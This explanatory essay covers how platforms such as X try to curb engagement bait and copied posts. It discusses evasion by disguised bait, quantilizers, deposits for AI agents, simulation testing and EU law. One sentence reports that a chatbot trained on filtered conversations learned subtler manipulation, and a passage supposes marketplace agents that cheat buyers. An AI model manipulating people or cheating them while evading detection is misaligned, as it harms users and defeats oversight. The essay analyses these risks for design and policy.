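In July 2026, X said it would remove creators from its revenue-sharing programme if they asked for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that X uses its AI model Grok to look for violations and may also suspend the accounts. X credits a copied post's paid views to the original uploader, even if the copier added a watermark or introduction. The company said it had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one cycle.

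Redirecting the money removes the reward for copying without taking anything down. But a count of detected copies can't show whether copying has declined, because it also rises when detection improves. The rule against asking for replies also doesn't cover posts that provoke replies by insulting people.

Partial enforcement of this kind can select for behaviour that evades detection. Suppose creators copy each style in proportion to its average earnings after enforcement, and X pays nothing for posts it catches.

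| | Overt bait | Disguised bait | Honest posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings if not caught | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of being caught | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Average earnings | 2 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Share at the start | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Share after 5 rounds | 2% | 30% | 68% |
| Share after 10 rounds | Under 0.1% | 67% | 33% |

With enforcement, bait falls from 50% to 32% of posts after five rounds but rises to 67% after ten, nearly all of it disguised. Without enforcement, overt bait would make up more than 99% of posts by then. To make honest posts the most rewarded style, X would have to catch more than a third of disguised bait.

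Shiffman describes a related problem as a "gravity well", in which blocking a trick increases the reward for anyone who gets around the block. She quotes Zuckerberg's 2018 statement that engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, wherever that limit is. If so, a stricter ban would only move the point at which content gets the most engagement. To remove the incentive to approach the limit, a platform would also have to reduce the reach of content near it.

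### Whether enforcement changes behaviour

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 X accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared posts that displayed a note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Corrected users posted as much as before, and their output of misleading posts did not change significantly. The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts were most misleading went on to post 10.2% more.

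A note somewhat reduces its target's reach but doesn't directly cut the author's pay, so this result may not apply to stronger penalties. Chuai and colleagues cite research in which deleting posts that broke the rules, or explaining their removal, reduced later violations. Temporary bans had mixed effects, with users posting more afterwards but at lower quality.

Enforcement can clearly reduce the behaviour it detects, but it can also lead to evasion. By Meta's own count, its tighter enforcement against Chinese advertisers roughly halved banned ads' share of revenue. However, Facebook's page farms set up new pages after losing their payments, and when researchers filtered a chatbot's training conversations, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation. It is harder to tell how much disguised behaviour replaces the behaviour that enforcement removes, because a platform would need a second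 measure that its detector doesn't use.

Openness about enforcement helps both honest and dishonest users. According to Hutchinson (2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*), X now lets people check whether it has restricted their content. An honest user can use this check to discover a mistake, but a spammer could use it to test variants until one escapes restriction. Hutchinson (2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*) reports that people already base posting advice on X's published ranking code.

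### Quantilizers

A platform can also optimize less strongly by replacing its ordinary ranker, which gives each slot to the post with the highest score, with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction, such as the top 10%.

Suppose 1,000 posts compete for a slot, and ten of them use a trick that gives them the ten highest scores. The ordinary ranker always picks one of the ten. The quantilizer picks at random from the top 100, so it chooses one of the ten only 10% of the time. More generally, picking at random from the top fraction *q* makes any post at most 1/*q* times as likely to win as it would be in a random draw from the whole pool, however high it scores.

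This protection works only while tricks are rare. If the page operator adds 90 variants of his trick, 100 of the 1,090 posts are tricks. The top 10% now contains 109 posts, and the quantilizer picks a trick 92% of the time.

Manheim also argues, more generally, that quantilizers can help stop the system that uses them from exploiting others or over-optimizing by accident, but don't protect it from being exploited or from failures caused by many interacting agents. A seller could use a quantilizer to restrain its own ad-writing model, but a scammer has no reason to use one.

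The platform could make flooding less useful by first picking an account at random and then picking one of its posts. The operator would then need more accounts instead of more posts, but accounts are easy to create unless the platform controls who can join.

### Identity, deposits and liability

An agent identifier links an AI agent to the person or company responsible for it. A marketplace could then carry an agent's bad reputation over to any fresh copy that replaces it. Identifiers fail if owners can borrow or buy identities. Meta's large Chinese agencies, for example, shared their accounts with smaller ones. Honest users also lose some privacy when they have to identify themselves.

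A deposit can discourage new copies even if the marketplace doesn't know who owns them. Suppose a dishonest agent earns $20 before complaints end its sales, and the marketplace catches it and keeps its deposit 40% of the time. Cheating loses money on average only if the deposit is more than $50. An owner with 1,000 such agents would have to deposit more than $50,000. If the marketplace caught 80% of cheats, a deposit of just over $25 per agent would be enough.

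Honest sellers would bear part of the cost. If mistaken complaints cost 1% of them a $50 deposit, the average loss would be 50 cents, but all of them would need the $50 in advance, which is easier for a large company than for someone starting out.

Legal liability lets victims recover their losses from an agent's owner, but only if they can find the owner and the owner can pay. The platform profits from the exploiter's business, and making the platform liable as well would change that incentive. It could also lead the platform to exclude honest sellers who are hard to check.

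Community Notes already has a reputation requirement. New contributors must earn "rating impact" by rating notes in line with the eventual consensus before they can write notes. Bertani and colleagues suspect that this encourages negative ratings, because finding one flaw in a note takes less effort than checking all its sources. They haven't tested this explanation, but if it is right, the reputation score has itself become a proxy that people optimize.

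### Costs and incentives

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Would a platform adopt it unprompted? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and quality signals | Platform, through lower engagement at first | Partly, and many already do |
| Bridging in the main feed | Platform if use falls, and partisan creators | Perhaps, if use doesn't fall |
| Cutting pay for bait and copies | Creators, including any wrongly penalized | Yes, to keep original creators |
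| Quantilizers | Platform, through lower predicted engagement | Probably not |
| Identifiers and deposits | New and small participants | Only if less fraud outweighs lost business |
| Testing populations before release | Platform, through delay and computing | Only if it expects to avoid a costly mistake |

Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that the benefits of quality signals took about two years to appear in Facebook's test, while engagement fell immediately. A manager judged on this quarter's engagement has little reason to wait for such slow benefits.

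Cooper and Arnao argue that weak competition makes the problem worse. People can't easily leave a network their friends use, so a platform can neglect users' experience and keep serving advertisers. They suggest antitrust enforcement, rules that let users of different platforms communicate, and limits on manipulative design. But they acknowledge that TikTok's arrival led rivals to copy its engagement ranking, so more competition doesn't automatically produce a better proxy.

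Bridging-based ranking may reduce the time people spend on platforms by less than companies fear. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes.

### Testing a rule on a population

A short A/B test can miss how creators adapt, so a platform can also simulate creators who earn rewards under the proposed rule and copy or revise what works. Some of them should be willing to cheat. After many rounds, the platform can check the outcome against a measure of quality that the rule doesn't use.

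*CoSimRec* (2026) adds coordinated accounts to a simulated recommender and measures how much of their content reaches ordinary users as the recommender learns from the activity. In tests on news, film and music data, the amount varied with the type of recommender, the accounts' strategy and the number of accounts. Targeted changes to the ranking could reduce it.

Such tests would catch a rule that rewards an obvious trick, but they can't rule out tricks the simulated participants never discover. If a company adjusts its ranking until it passes one fixed simulation, the simulation becomes another proxy. An outside auditor could reduce this risk by adding participants the company hasn't seen.

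Auditors also need data from the real platform. Shiffman recommends regular random samples of what users see, along with figures on how many people see harmful content and how often. She proposes checking whether harmful posts become more common as predicted engagement rises, which would directly test whether the proxy favours them.

### Legal duties

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover recommender and advertising systems, and how deliberate manipulation or automated exploitation affects the risks. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for a yearly independent audit.

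These duties describe the loop fairly closely, but the Act doesn't require platforms to simulate how participants would adapt. A platform could therefore assess a new ranking using only today's content. The European Commission's preliminary finding against Meta over scam ads will help show how much the Act requires when outsiders cause harm by exploiting a platform's systems.

The Act also requires these platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling users. This option probably has a limited effect when people must choose it themselves, since Stray says only 1% or 2% of users change such controls.

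*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Australia's government is moving towards making chronological feeds the default. A national default would change the incentives of everyone who posts for Australians, including the operators of 365 Daily News in Vietnam, so it could show how creators adapt, which smaller experiments miss. A chronological feed still has a proxy, recency, which operators can exploit by posting more often. But if the feed shows only accounts that people follow, operators would first have to persuade people to follow them.
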